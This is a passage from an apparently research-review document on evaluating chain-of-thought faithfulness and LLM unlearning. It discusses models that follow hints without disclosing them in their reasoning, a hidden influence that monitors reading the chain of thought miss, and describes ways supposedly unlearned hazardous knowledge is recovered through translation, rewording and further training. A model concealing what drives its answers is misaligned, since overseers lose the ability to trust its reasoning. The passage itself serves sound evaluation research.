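To separate incompleteness from unfaithfulness, Zaman and Srivastava had each model answer every hinted question 128 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. They reasoned that if a chain of thought had left the hint out for brevity, another attempt might include it, whereas a genuinely unfaithful model would go on leaving it out. Their measure, faithful@k, is the estimated chance that at least one of k chains acknowledges the hint. If n of the samples followed the hint and c of those acknowledged it, then for one question

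faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chains leave the hint out. The overall score is the average over questions, excluding those where fewer than 32 samples followed the hint.

With the professor's opinion as the hint, Gemma's score was close to 90 percent at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 50. The other two hints produced almost no increase in the small models. The authors conclude that much of the unfaithfulness found by hint tests is consistent with incompleteness.

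The trouble is that faithful@k can't fall as k grows, and it rises quickly even when acknowledgements are rare. If a model acknowledges the hint with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one acknowledgement in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 10 percent:

| Number of chains | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one acknowledgement | 10% | 19% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 97% |

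A model that hides the hint nine times out of ten would score 81 percent at k = 16. But an overseer normally reads only the one chain of thought that came with the answer, so the relevant figure for oversight is still 10 percent.

Zaman and Srivastava anticipate the objection that they are picking out lucky runs. They concede that faithful@k cannot settle this for any single question, but they argue that the flat curves are evidence against chance. If acknowledgement were a matter of chance, the scores should grow in a similar way for every type of hint and differ only in where they start. They think the type of hint determines whether a model can produce a faithful explanation at all.

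The formula shows that the starting rate matters more than this reply implies. In the original hint test, which used one chain of thought per question, Gemma acknowledged the professor's opinion in 17.8 percent of the relevant cases, the metadata in 0.5 percent and the black squares in 0.6 percent. With sixteen independent attempts at those rates, the chance of at least one acknowledgement would be about 96, 8 and 9 percent. For the professor's opinion, the same calculation gives 33 percent for Llama-3.2-3B and 55 percent for Llama-3-8B. The real scores should be somewhat lower, because acknowledgement rates vary between questions and averaging over unequal rates lowers the result. The reported scores roughly match this. Chance with different starting rates can therefore produce both the steep curves and the flat ones, so the flat curves are not evidence against the chance explanation.

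The experiment shows that models which usually leave out the professor's opinion can mention it, but not why they usually omit it. The paper's abstract attributes the omission to tight token limits, but every chain of thought in this experiment had the same limit. The authors sampled more chains because they considered lengthening each one unreliable.

### How much of the hint's effect passes through the text

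The strongest part of Zaman and Srivastava's case is an analysis of cause and effect. A hint can influence the answer directly, because the model still sees it when answering, or indirectly, by changing the reasoning that the model then reads. To separate the two routes, they mix prompts and chains of thought. Let P(prompt, chain) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer:

- Direct effect = P(hinted prompt, original chain) − P(original prompt, original chain)
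- Indirect effect = P(original prompt, hinted chain) − P(original prompt, original chain)

where the hinted chain is the one the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 5 percent to begin with, 25 percent when the researcher adds the hint but keeps the old reasoning, and 45 percent when the researcher keeps the old prompt but substitutes the new reasoning. The direct effect is 20 points and the indirect effect is 40.

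The chains tested did not mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma on the science questions, but smaller for Llama-3-8B on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA. When the metadata gave the answer away, most of the influence was generally direct. When the hint was the black squares, more of the influence went through the reasoning. Qwen-3-32B was an exception, because its reasoning after a metadata hint made the hinted answer less probable on average.

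So the written reasoning often affects the answer, even when it doesn't mention the hint. This is evidence against the idea that the text is only added after the decision, but it is much weaker evidence that the text is faithful. If the professor's opinion leads a model to construct a bad argument for option B, the argument will make B more probable when the model reads it back, and a reader will still think the argument was the reason. The paper's examples include chains like this. In one, the model reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that has to be free of obstructions. Some chains may also state the answer outright, in which case the model could just be copying it.

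Zaman and Srivastava have good reason to recommend that researchers report such an analysis alongside a hint test, because the analysis measures whether the text affected the answer, while the hint test measures whether the text disclosed the hint. For monitoring, finding that the text affected the answer but did not disclose the hint can be more worrying than either result alone, since a chain of thought that carries a hidden influence into the answer looks like ordinary reasoning.

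### Training a model toward one test and scoring it with another

All these comparisons apply several tests to a fixed model. Sun and colleagues instead trained models to do better on one test and checked whether their scores on the others rose too. If two tests measure the same property, training that raises scores on one should usually raise scores on the other.

Their framework, FaithMATE, generates 40 chains of thought for each question and scores them all with one test. It then trains the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. The researchers did this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two question sets, OpenBookQA and LogiQA. They trained toward five tests: early answering, added mistakes, paraphrasing, filler tokens and a graded version of FUR that measures the share of steps whose unlearning changes the answer.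 They used a sixth test, Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP, only for scoring. It compares how much each word of the prompt contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the reasoning.

Each cell below gives the number of configurations, meaning combinations of model, training method and pair of tests, in which the second score improved:

| Trained toward | Scored with | OpenBookQA | LogiQA |
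|---|---|---|---|
| A text-corruption test | Another text-corruption test | 45 of 72 | 51 of 72 |
| A text-corruption test | FUR | 22 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| FUR | A text-corruption test or CC-SHAP | 24 of 30 | 23 of 25 |

If training moved the other scores up or down at random, about half of the configurations would improve. The first row is above half, though not by much on OpenBookQA. Training toward a text-corruption test raised the FUR score more often than it raised other text-corruption scores. The opposite would be expected if contextual and parametric tests formed two separate groups.

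Sun and colleagues conclude that the link between the two kinds of test is positive but asymmetric, and that FUR is the more reliable training target because its gains carry over to the other tests more consistently. The counts give little support to the asymmetry. Text-corruption training improved FUR in 40 of 48 configurations (83 percent), and FUR training improved the contextual scores in 47 of 55 (85 percent). The second count excludes the LogiQA results of one model whose imitation training there had gone badly. The full results show four declines and one negligible gain for that model on LogiQA, and including them brings the count to 48 of 60 (80 percent).

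The high rates could arise even if the tests measure different properties, because each score compares the trained model with the untrained one, and a gain may come from anything the training changed. Accuracy is one possible common cause, since it rose in every configuration on OpenBookQA. It can't be the whole explanation, because average accuracy hardly moved on LogiQA, where shared gains between text-corruption tests were at least as common. Sun and colleagues read examples and attribute most of the shared gains to reasoning that better matches the final answer, which is close to what Parcalabescu and Frank say the tests measure. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen chains would help to show how much of the improvement depends on the test used to pick the chains.

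Failures to transfer are also ambiguous, because the training may have been too weak to raise any score. Imitation training improved the score it targeted in 26 of 30 configurations, and preference training did so in 29. The gains were small throughout, averaging 0.013 for imitation training and 0.020 for preference training on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1.

The clearest sign that the tests measure distinct properties comes from paraphrasing. Training models toward the added-mistakes test lowered their paraphrasing scores in 8 of 12 configurations. Sun and colleagues point out that paraphrasing, unlike the other text-corruption tests, rewards a model for keeping its answer. They also merged pairs of Llama models, each trained toward a different test. All six merged models scored higher than the original model on early answering, added mistakes and filler tokens, but lower on paraphrasing,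 even though three of them had a parent trained toward it.

One simple explanation is that the merged models had become more sensitive to any change in their written reasoning. If so, early answering, added mistakes and filler tokens would all measure the same property, sensitivity to the text. That is only part of faithfulness, and a model can have too much of it, as when a mere rewording changes its answer.

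Sun and colleagues left the hint test out of FaithMATE because its results depend so much on the acknowledgement detector, for which they cite Young. They also don't claim that any of their six tests is valid, since there was no known correct answer to compare them with. For replication, their results are most useful for showing when it is risky to substitute one test for another. Replacing early answering with filler tokens is a fairly small change, because both remove reasoning and check whether the answer stays the same. Replacing either with a hint test or FUR changes the question, and often the set of cases that can be scored.

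## Unlearning as lower accuracy and as resistance to recovery

Faithfulness tests disagree partly because they measure different properties under one name. Unlearning research has the same problem, because papers call unlearning successful when they have shown any one of three things:

- The model answers questions about the forget set worse than before. Researchers measure this with multiple-choice accuracy, or with the overlap between the model's answer and the true one.
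- The model behaves like a retrained reference, a model trained without the forget set. The usual measures are the truth ratio and a statistic called forget quality.
- Nobody can readily bring the knowledge back. Researchers measure this by rewording the questions or training the model further, and then checking its accuracy again.

A model can meet one of these standards and fail the others. For example, a model that replies in gibberish has low accuracy, but it doesn't resemble a reference model retrained without the data to be unlearned, which would give a fluent wrong answer.

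### Worse answers on the forget set

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, has 3,668 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, according to *TULIP* (2026). Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25 percent right. If a model scores 65 percent before unlearning and 27 percent afterwards, its answers no longer show much knowledge of these subjects.

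In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82 percent judged success with fixed sets of questions about what the model should forget and retain. When they made harmless changes to the questions in popular benchmarks, some of the supposedly forgotten information reappeared.

When a model answers in its own words, researchers often use ROUGE-L recall, the share of the true answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this score is misleading. Asked which language an invented novelist writes in, the original model answered that she typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning, it answered, "She mainly writes in English." The score fell from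 1.00 to 0.20 because the two sentences share only three words, but the new answer still reveals the fact. Li and colleagues call this spurious unlearning. They think training that makes one wording less probable shifts the probability to similar wordings. Another of their models repeated the word "always" and got a perfect forgetting score.

### Resembling a model that never saw the material

A retrained reference sets a stricter standard, but few researchers have the money or the training data to make one. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, avoided this problem by using invented facts. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, trained existing models on them, and set the task of unlearning 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The models' earlier training data contained nothing about these authors, so a copy trained only on the remaining authors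 is a retrained reference, and making it takes only a short training run.

Their truth ratio compares wrong answers with the right one:

R = (average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length)) / P(paraphrased right answer)^(1/length)

P is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and the exponent stops long answers from scoring low just because of their length. Maini and colleagues paraphrase the right answer because training may have inflated the probability of the original wording. If the length-adjusted probabilities are 0.10 for the wrong answers and 0.50 for the right one, R is 0.2 and the probabilities clearly favour the right answer. If both are 0.30, R is 1 and the probabilities favour neither.

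Even a reference model that was never trained on data about the authors assigns some wrong answers a higher probability than the correct answer and others a lower one. The unlearned model should therefore match the reference model's whole distribution of truth ratios. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions. A value near 1 means the test found no evidence that the distributions differ.

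A test that finds no difference may have had too few questions to detect one. Suppose the largest gap between the distributions is 0.2. With 2 forgotten authors, and so 40 questions, the p-value is about 0.4, which looks like successful unlearning. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the same gap gives a p-value below one in a million.

Papers also calculate the scores differently. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) defines forget quality as the logarithm of the p-value and shows that the result depends heavily on whether the reference answer is the original or the paraphrase. *TULIP* calculates model utility, TOFU's score for retained abilities, as an average of ROUGE scores, while *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) uses a harmonic mean that also includes probabilities and truth ratios. Two papers can therefore report different utility scores on TOFU for the same model.

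### Knowledge that is hidden but still there

A model could do well on all of these measures and still have the knowledge in its weights. Earlier researchers had recovered supposedly forgotten facts, but Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, were probably the first to define the gap between hiding and removing knowledge clearly and build a test around it. By their definition, unlearning removes a fact only if the final weights would have been no different, in any predictable way, had the fact been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true date had been 1949, training would have left slightly different weights, and complete unlearning would erase that difference. In symbols,

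I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, the amount that one reveals about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They split the facts at random into two groups, unlearn both, then train the model further on the first group and test it only on the second. Training on all the facts would show little, since any model would learn them. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing one, such as the year the World Health Organization was founded, doesn't help anyone guess another. If accuracy on the second group rises anyway, the facts were probably still in the weights and the further training undid a general tendency to withhold such facts.

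They mainly tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on three sets of facts learned in pretraining, the main phase of training. These were dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. They tried three unlearning methods:

- gradient ascent with a penalty for losing other knowledge
- training on wrong answers
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text

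The further training brought accuracy on the held-out facts back to at least 88 percent of the original model's. This figure covers cases where unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy by no more than 5 percent on knowledge it was meant to keep.

The results differed for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning, which is extra training after the main phase. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for invented people, then had it unlearn them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35 percent for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They used only one such dataset, but the finding matters for TOFU, where the facts also come from fine-tuning.

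To see whether the test could detect well-hidden knowledge, they also built a model that withheld some birthdays while still giving others. They trained only the later layers to withhold the chosen birthdays, while the early layers held all of them. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell from 98 to 35 percent, and the test brought it back to 83 percent. They accept that passing the test would not prove removal, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model.

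### What "percent recovered" means

Deeb and Roger's abstract describes the 88 percent as a share of the accuracy before unlearning, but their formula divides by the original model's accuracy after the same further training. That is sensible, because further training can also get a model used to the question format. However, their figure isn't directly comparable with one that divides by the original model's accuracy without the further training.

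Suppose that guessing gives 25 percent, the original model scores 65, and unlearning reduces this to 30. Further training raises the unlearned model to 57.2 and would raise the original to 68. A paper could report any of these recovery rates:

| Definition | Calculation | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the original accuracy | 57.2 / 65 | 88.0% |
| Share of the original model's accuracy after the same training | 57.2 / 68 | 84.1% |
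| Share of the original accuracy above chance | (57.2 − 25) / (65 − 25) | 80.5% |
| Share of the lost accuracy | (57.2 − 30) / (65 − 30) | 77.7% |

The definitions give fairly similar results here because most of the accuracy came back. They differ more when little of it comes back. A model that only guesses counts as recovering 38 percent of the original accuracy (25 / 65), but none of the accuracy above chance.

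In the birthday result, a recovery rate below 35 percent may mean that almost nothing came back. When Deeb and Roger gave the same further training to a model that had never learned the birthdays, it reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy. If the original model knew about 98 percent of them, as in the test with hidden birthdays, a model that knew none before the further training would show a recovery rate of about 32 percent.

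### Rewording the questions and training on unrelated text

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and the gradient-ascent method LLMU on two chat models. Without changing the weights, they first reworded questions, translated them, or put solved questions on another subject before them. The largest accuracy increase they report is 1,750 percent.

That increase is less impressive than it sounds. A Llama model scored 1.0 percent on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after LLMU, and 17.8 percent when the questions were in Farsi, which is still worse than guessing. The scores are so low because the model usually gave no answer. Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on the questions it did answer, and dividing the first figure by the second gives the approximate share of questions answered:

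| Llama after LLMU | Accuracy | Accuracy when it answered | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, in English | 1.0% | 51.4% | 2% |
| Cybersecurity, in Farsi | 17.8% | 46.8% | 38% |
| Biology, in English | 3.0% | 59.4% | 5% |
| Biology, in Hindi | 37.4% | 48.6% | 77% |

Translation made the model answer more often, but its answers were no more accurate. The knowledge seems to have been there in English too, although the few questions the model answered in English may have been easy ones. The evidence from prompts is weaker for RMU. On the biology questions, the most effective prompt for the Llama model began with solved mathematics questions. It raised overall accuracy from 10.8 to 21.3 percent, but the model was right on only 30.4 percent of the questions it answered, not far above chance.

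Their other experiment is more convincing. They trained the unlearned models further on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. On biology questions from WMDP, the accuracy of the Llama model unlearned with RMU rose from 10.8 to 72.0 percent, compared with 71.0 percent before unlearning. Across both models, both methods and three sets of questions, accuracy returned to at least 92 percent of its original level. Ordinary web pages are very unlikely to have taught the models that many expert answers. Doshi and Stickland conclude that the unlearning methods train a filter that makes the model refuse, instead of removing the information.

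### What newer methods have changed

Later work mostly agrees about the older methods. Shankar and colleagues report that unlearning is no more robust than ordinary safety training, since both mainly obscure knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) lists further studies in which rephrased or translated questions brought out forgotten information.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation and a better method. A model's internal activity varies mostly along a few dominant directions, which many different texts share. They found that common unlearning methods mainly change the model along these directions, and that further training often reverses more than 90 percent of the change. Their method pushes the changes into the minor directions instead. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's design of held-out facts on Llama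 3.1, and the best results came from combining it with two other recent techniques. The arrows show accuracy after unlearning and then after further training:

| Questions | Original model | RMU | Newer combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
| WMDP, biology | 64.0% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 33.0% → 64.3% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

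The RMU column is close to a direct replication of Deeb and Roger. Accuracy returned to 95 percent of the original on cybersecurity and 94 percent on dates, but to only 78 percent on biology. The biology result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier minimum of 88 percent. Xiao and colleagues filtered the questions further, and their RMU model had lost 30 percent of its MMLU accuracy, far more than the 5 percent limit Deeb and Roger used for their figure.

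The newer combination did much better, and its final score on biology was barely above chance. On cybersecurity, it ended at 55 percent of the original accuracy but only 20 percent of the original accuracy above chance, so about half or about a fifth of the knowledge seems to have come back, depending on the definition.

Xiao and colleagues also report the gap between the scores before and after further training, which can mislead in another way. On cybersecurity, adding their method to the other two techniques reduced the gap from 17.0 to 5.7 points. About half of that reduction came from a higher score before further training (25.9 instead of 20.2 percent), and the rest came from a lower score afterward.

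The results are good evidence of resistance to recovery but weaker evidence of removal, because the theory behind the method is partly about how quickly further training restores the minor directions. Xiao and colleagues argue that this happens too slowly for an attacker with limited resources to bring them back, which may be enough for a developer who wants to deter misuse. Xiao and colleagues tested only attacks that use further training and suggest testing adversarial prompts in future work.

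Other recent papers test recovery by training on the forget set. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a new method regained the forgotten answers more slowly than gradient ascent and two other baselines, but did not match the retrained reference. The method in *BLADE* (2026) got a near-perfect score from a judge model when forgetting 1 percent of TOFU, but both it and its closest rival did worse after this kind of training. Even a model that never knew the facts can learn them from the forget set, so a decline alone does not show that the knowledge had survived. Comparing the speed of relearning with that of a retrained reference is much more informative.

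### Whether the test puts knowledge into the model

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply this objection more widely in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They argue that recovery tests can add information to a model and then count it as knowledge that unlearning failed to remove. Their clearest evidence comes from TOFU, a benchmark several of them had worked on. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors and trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on some of them. Its accuracy on the rest rose significantly, although it could not have known anything about these people before the training.

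This is probably because invented facts follow patterns. Maini and colleagues report that in the first draft of TOFU, GPT-4 gave most of the invented authors birth dates between 1970 and 1980, very often in August, and repeatedly used words like "echoes" and "whispers" in their book titles. They reduced this by specifying each author's details in advance, but some patterns may have remained. The correct options in the multiple-choice version may also be recognisable by their style. A model that learns such patterns gets better at guessing without knowing anything about a particular author.

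Feng and colleagues' case against adversarial prompts is weaker. In one such test, researchers search for a string of 100 tokens that raises accuracy when placed before any question. One of these strings raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55 percent on about 1,300 WMDP biology questions. Feng and colleagues calculate that encoding that many answers takes about 1,430 bits (1,300 × 2 × 0.55) and that a string of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500, so the string could in principle contain the answers. But the researchers had built it using fewer than ten questions, which could hardly have supplied the answers to the other 1,290.

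In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues overtrained a model on the biology questions and used it to find such a string. The string raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 percent, which they take as a sign that the string carried knowledge into the model. But the ordinary model had never undergone unlearning, so the string may instead have drawn out knowledge the model already contained.

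Feng and colleagues also show that the verdict can depend on how researchers score multiple-choice answers. With an adversarial prompt, a model scored 53.9 percent when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3 percent when they checked the text it wrote. Further training restored accuracy much more when they compared letter probabilities than when they compared the probabilities of the full answers, especially for models unlearned with negative preference optimization, a gentler method related to gradient ascent. A low score in one format doesn't cancel a high score in another because, they argue, a model that can still produce the information in a different format has not truly unlearned it. They recommend reporting results in several formats and limiting how much information a test may add.

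### Comparing with a model that never knew

Deeb and Roger address part of the objection by testing held-out facts, which their further training never includes. But the Phi-1.5 result shows that held-out facts can share patterns with the training facts. Researchers can check for this by giving the same further training to a model that never knew the material. Deeb and Roger did so for the birthdays, and the 31.2 percent result shows that little leaked. They could not do it for facts learned in pretraining, because they would have had to pretrain a new model without those facts.

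Two studies of image classifiers show how much it can matter to compare an unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten data. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) made models forget one class of images, then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to test whether it could still identify that class. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, it did so 92 percent of the time after one unlearning method and 67 percent after another. For a model retrained without the class, the figure was 77 percent, because features learned from other images are enough to recognise the class. The second method therefore shows no sign of leftover knowledge by this test, although both methods would look like failures without the comparison.

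Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, build the control into the score. They retrain only a classifier's last layer, on artificial data points, and see whether the forgotten class returns. Their Relearning Score combines the rise in accuracy on the forgotten class, R_f, with R_r, which is 1 minus any loss of accuracy on the other classes:

RS = 2 R_r R_f / (R_r + R_f)

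They then subtract the score of a model retrained without that class. What remains is excess recoverability, the part that a model without the knowledge would not show. The authors warn that a high score with almost no excess isn't evidence of leftover knowledge. The scores and the average excess below are rough calculations from their average accuracies on CIFAR-10, and the last column is the figure they report:

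| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten class, before and after the test | Relearning Score | Average excess | Largest excess for any class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0% → 33% | 0.49 | – | – |
| Finetune | 0% → 32% | 0.48 | −0.01 | +0.18 |
| Negative Gradient+ | 0% → 23% | 0.37 | −0.12 | +0.11 |
| DELETE | 0% → 95% | 0.96 | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Bad Teacher | 1% → 96% | 0.95 | +0.46 | +0.77 |

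All four unlearned models seem to have retained some of what they were meant to forget when they are judged without the control, but the evidence is strong only for DELETE and Bad Teacher once the control is included. The reported maximum is a poor guide for the other two because it takes the worst of ten classes, so it can be positive even for a method that is no more recoverable than the control on average. The maximum suits a worst-case audit, but such an audit should also show how much the excess over the control varies by chance.

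The same subtraction would work for language models. In the invented example, suppose a model that never knew the facts reached 33 percent after the same training. The original model reached 68 percent, so prior knowledge could explain 35 points of its score. The unlearned model reached 57.2 percent, which means it recovered 24.2 of those 35 points, or 69 percent. That is lower than any figure in the earlier table, but the unlearning still clearly failed to remove the facts.

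Such controls are easiest to run for facts taught in fine-tuning, as in TOFU. But Deeb and Roger found these facts easier to remove, so a method that passes on them may fail on knowledge from pretraining, which is what safety researchers usually care about. When a control is impossible, further training on unrelated text is a reasonable alternative because it is very unlikely to teach the answers.

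### When the low score replicates and the claim of removal fails

Low WMDP scores after RMU have replicated well. Deeb and Roger, Doshi and Stickland, and Xiao and colleagues all found them, as did Łucki and colleagues, whose results Feng and colleagues describe. On the biology questions, Zephyr, an open 7-billion-parameter model, scored 29.9 percent after RMU in Łucki and colleagues' study and 14.6 percent in Doshi and Stickland's. Scoring probably explains most of the difference, since Doshi and Stickland counted unanswered questions as wrong in their figure.

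In all four studies, most of the lost accuracy also came back after further training. Łucki and colleagues trained the model on a few examples from the retain set, and accuracy rose to 62.4 percent, close to the 64.4 percent before unlearning. These recoveries don't contradict the low scores. A team that reruns RMU and gets about 27 percent has confirmed that the model answers less accurately, but repeating the same test would not show whether the knowledge was gone, however many teams did it.

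The recoveries are strong evidence against removal because they came from different kinds of training. Training on other forgotten facts might pass on shared patterns, but training on general web text is very unlikely to do so, and the two gave similar results. A failed recovery is much weaker evidence of removal, since a different test might still recover the knowledge. A later recovery counts against a paper's claim that its model no longer has the knowledge, even if every score in the paper replicates, but it doesn't count against a claim only that the model scores lower on WMDP.

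## When the choice of metric changes the ranking

Many papers claim that one unlearning method removes more than another, or that one model's chains of thought are more faithful than another's. Such a comparison can still hold under a different metric that changes every score, for example if the new metric raises all the scores by the same amount.

The comparison between A and B is in doubt only if one metric ranks A above B and another ranks B above A. These rank reversals are common in both fields, and some have mundane explanations.

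### Twelve models in two orders

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. To calculate it, rank the n items by each metric, take the difference d between each item's two ranks, and put the squares into

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are exactly opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Young's 12 models make a good example, because his pipeline and his Claude judge scored the same transcripts:

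| Model | Pipeline rate | Judge rate | Pipeline rank | Judge rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% | 1 | 7 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 80.2% | 56.9% | 7 | 10 | 9 |
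| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% | 81.0% | 9 | 3 | 36 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The squared differences sum to 94, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 94) / (12 × 143) ≈ 0.67

Two models account for 72 of the 94 in summed squared rank differences. Qwen3.5-27B falls from 1st with the pipeline to 7th with the judge, and OLMo-3.1-32B rises from 9th to 3rd. Without those two, the correlation among the other ten is 0.93. The bottom of the ranking is stable but the top is not, although Young writes that both are. His 95 percent interval for the correlation across all 12 models is 0.16 to 0.90, so 12 models are too few to show whether the two detectors would usually agree about other models.

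Counting pairs shows how often the choice of detector changes which of two models ranks as more faithful. Twelve models make 66 pairs, and the two detectors order 15 of them differently, or nearly one in four. Some of these reversals are more serious than others. DeepSeek-R1 leads GPT-OSS-120B by 0.1 points on the pipeline, where sampling error alone could move the difference by about two points either way, and trails it by ten points on the judge. These results hardly contradict each other, because the first is effectively a tie. The reversal between Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B is more serious, because Qwen leads by 27 points on one metric and trails by 13 on the other.

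Even that reversal could arise without any difference in how the two models write about hints. The detectors disagree most when the hint is the professor's opinion, and some models follow that hint more readily than others. A model with many such cases will see its score fall more when the judge replaces the pipeline, even if it treats each type of hint exactly as the other models do. Ranking the models within each type of hint would test this. OLMo-3.1-32B may also rank low with the pipeline partly because the pipeline's judges read shorter excerpts.

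Two metrics can have similar averages and still rank models differently. The overall rate of Young's pattern matcher is closer to the judge's than to the pipeline's. But if we take his per-model rates at face value, the matcher's ranking has a correlation of 0.99 with the pipeline's and only 0.63 with the judge's. The high correlation with the pipeline is not surprising, because the pipeline starts with the same patterns.

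### Eight unlearning methods on one leaderboard

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. Each method had to make a Llama model with 1 billion parameters forget a tenth of the authors. Dorna and colleagues combined ten metrics into three scores between 0 and 1:

- The memorization score combines four measures of how well the model still produces the forgotten answers, each subtracted from 1. Despite the name, a higher score means that the model shows less knowledge.
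- The privacy score measures how closely the model resembles a retrained reference under four membership inference attacks.
- The utility score combines TOFU's measure of retained abilities with a check for gibberish in answers about the forgotten authors.

Following the procedure of a 2025 unlearning competition, they took the harmonic mean of the three, which is 3 / (1/M + 1/P + 1/U). The harmonic mean stays close to the lowest score, so a method can't make up for one terrible result with two excellent ones. They also published a second ranking without the privacy score:

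| Method | What it trains the model to do | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | Make the forgotten answers less likely (a simpler form of NPO) | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | Scramble its internal activity on the forget set | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | Copy its own output with less confidence in the forgotten words | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
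| AltPO | Prefer plausible alternative answers | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | Answer "I don't know" | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | Make the forgotten answers less likely than in the original model | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | Prefer "I don't know" to the forgotten answer | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | Do gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

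SimNPO ranks first and GradDiff last when all three scores are included. When the privacy score is left out, GradDiff ranks first and SimNPO sixth. The rank correlation between the two orders is about −0.6, so methods that rank high in one tend to rank low in the other.

Dorna and colleagues explain that GradDiff forgets too aggressively. The reference model, retrained without the forget set, gets a memorization score of only 0.31, since it can still guess and write in the expected style. SimNPO stops close to that level, while GradDiff goes far beyond it and behaves unlike the reference. Without privacy, their formula would give the reference about 0.47, behind six of the eight methods, so the resulting ranking can't be measuring resemblance to the reference. (Their second table lists 0.58 for the reference, apparently carried over from the first.)

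If the developer only wants the model to stop giving hazardous answers, though, doing worse than the reference may not be a defect. The ranking therefore reverses mostly because the metrics reflect different goals for unlearning, with one rewarding worse answers and the other rewarding resemblance to a retrained model.

The paper acknowledges that different ranking schemes can produce very different rankings, and it leaves the choice of an ideal scheme to others. It also notes that researchers have not agreed which metrics to use for choosing a method's settings and which to keep for the final comparison. In its experiments, each method's settings were chosen by memorization and utility alone, because a developer would not normally have the retrained reference model that the privacy score needs. The methods were then ranked with privacy included. GradDiff probably suffered from this, since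 the selection rewarded settings that forgot as much as possible. With less aggressive settings, it might not have come last.

### What the weights decide

Every overall score gives each part a weight, and the weights can decide the winner. Suppose three invented methods have these scores for forgetting and for retained ability:

| Method | Forgetting | Retained ability | Weights 70/30 | Weights 50/50 | Weights 30/70 |
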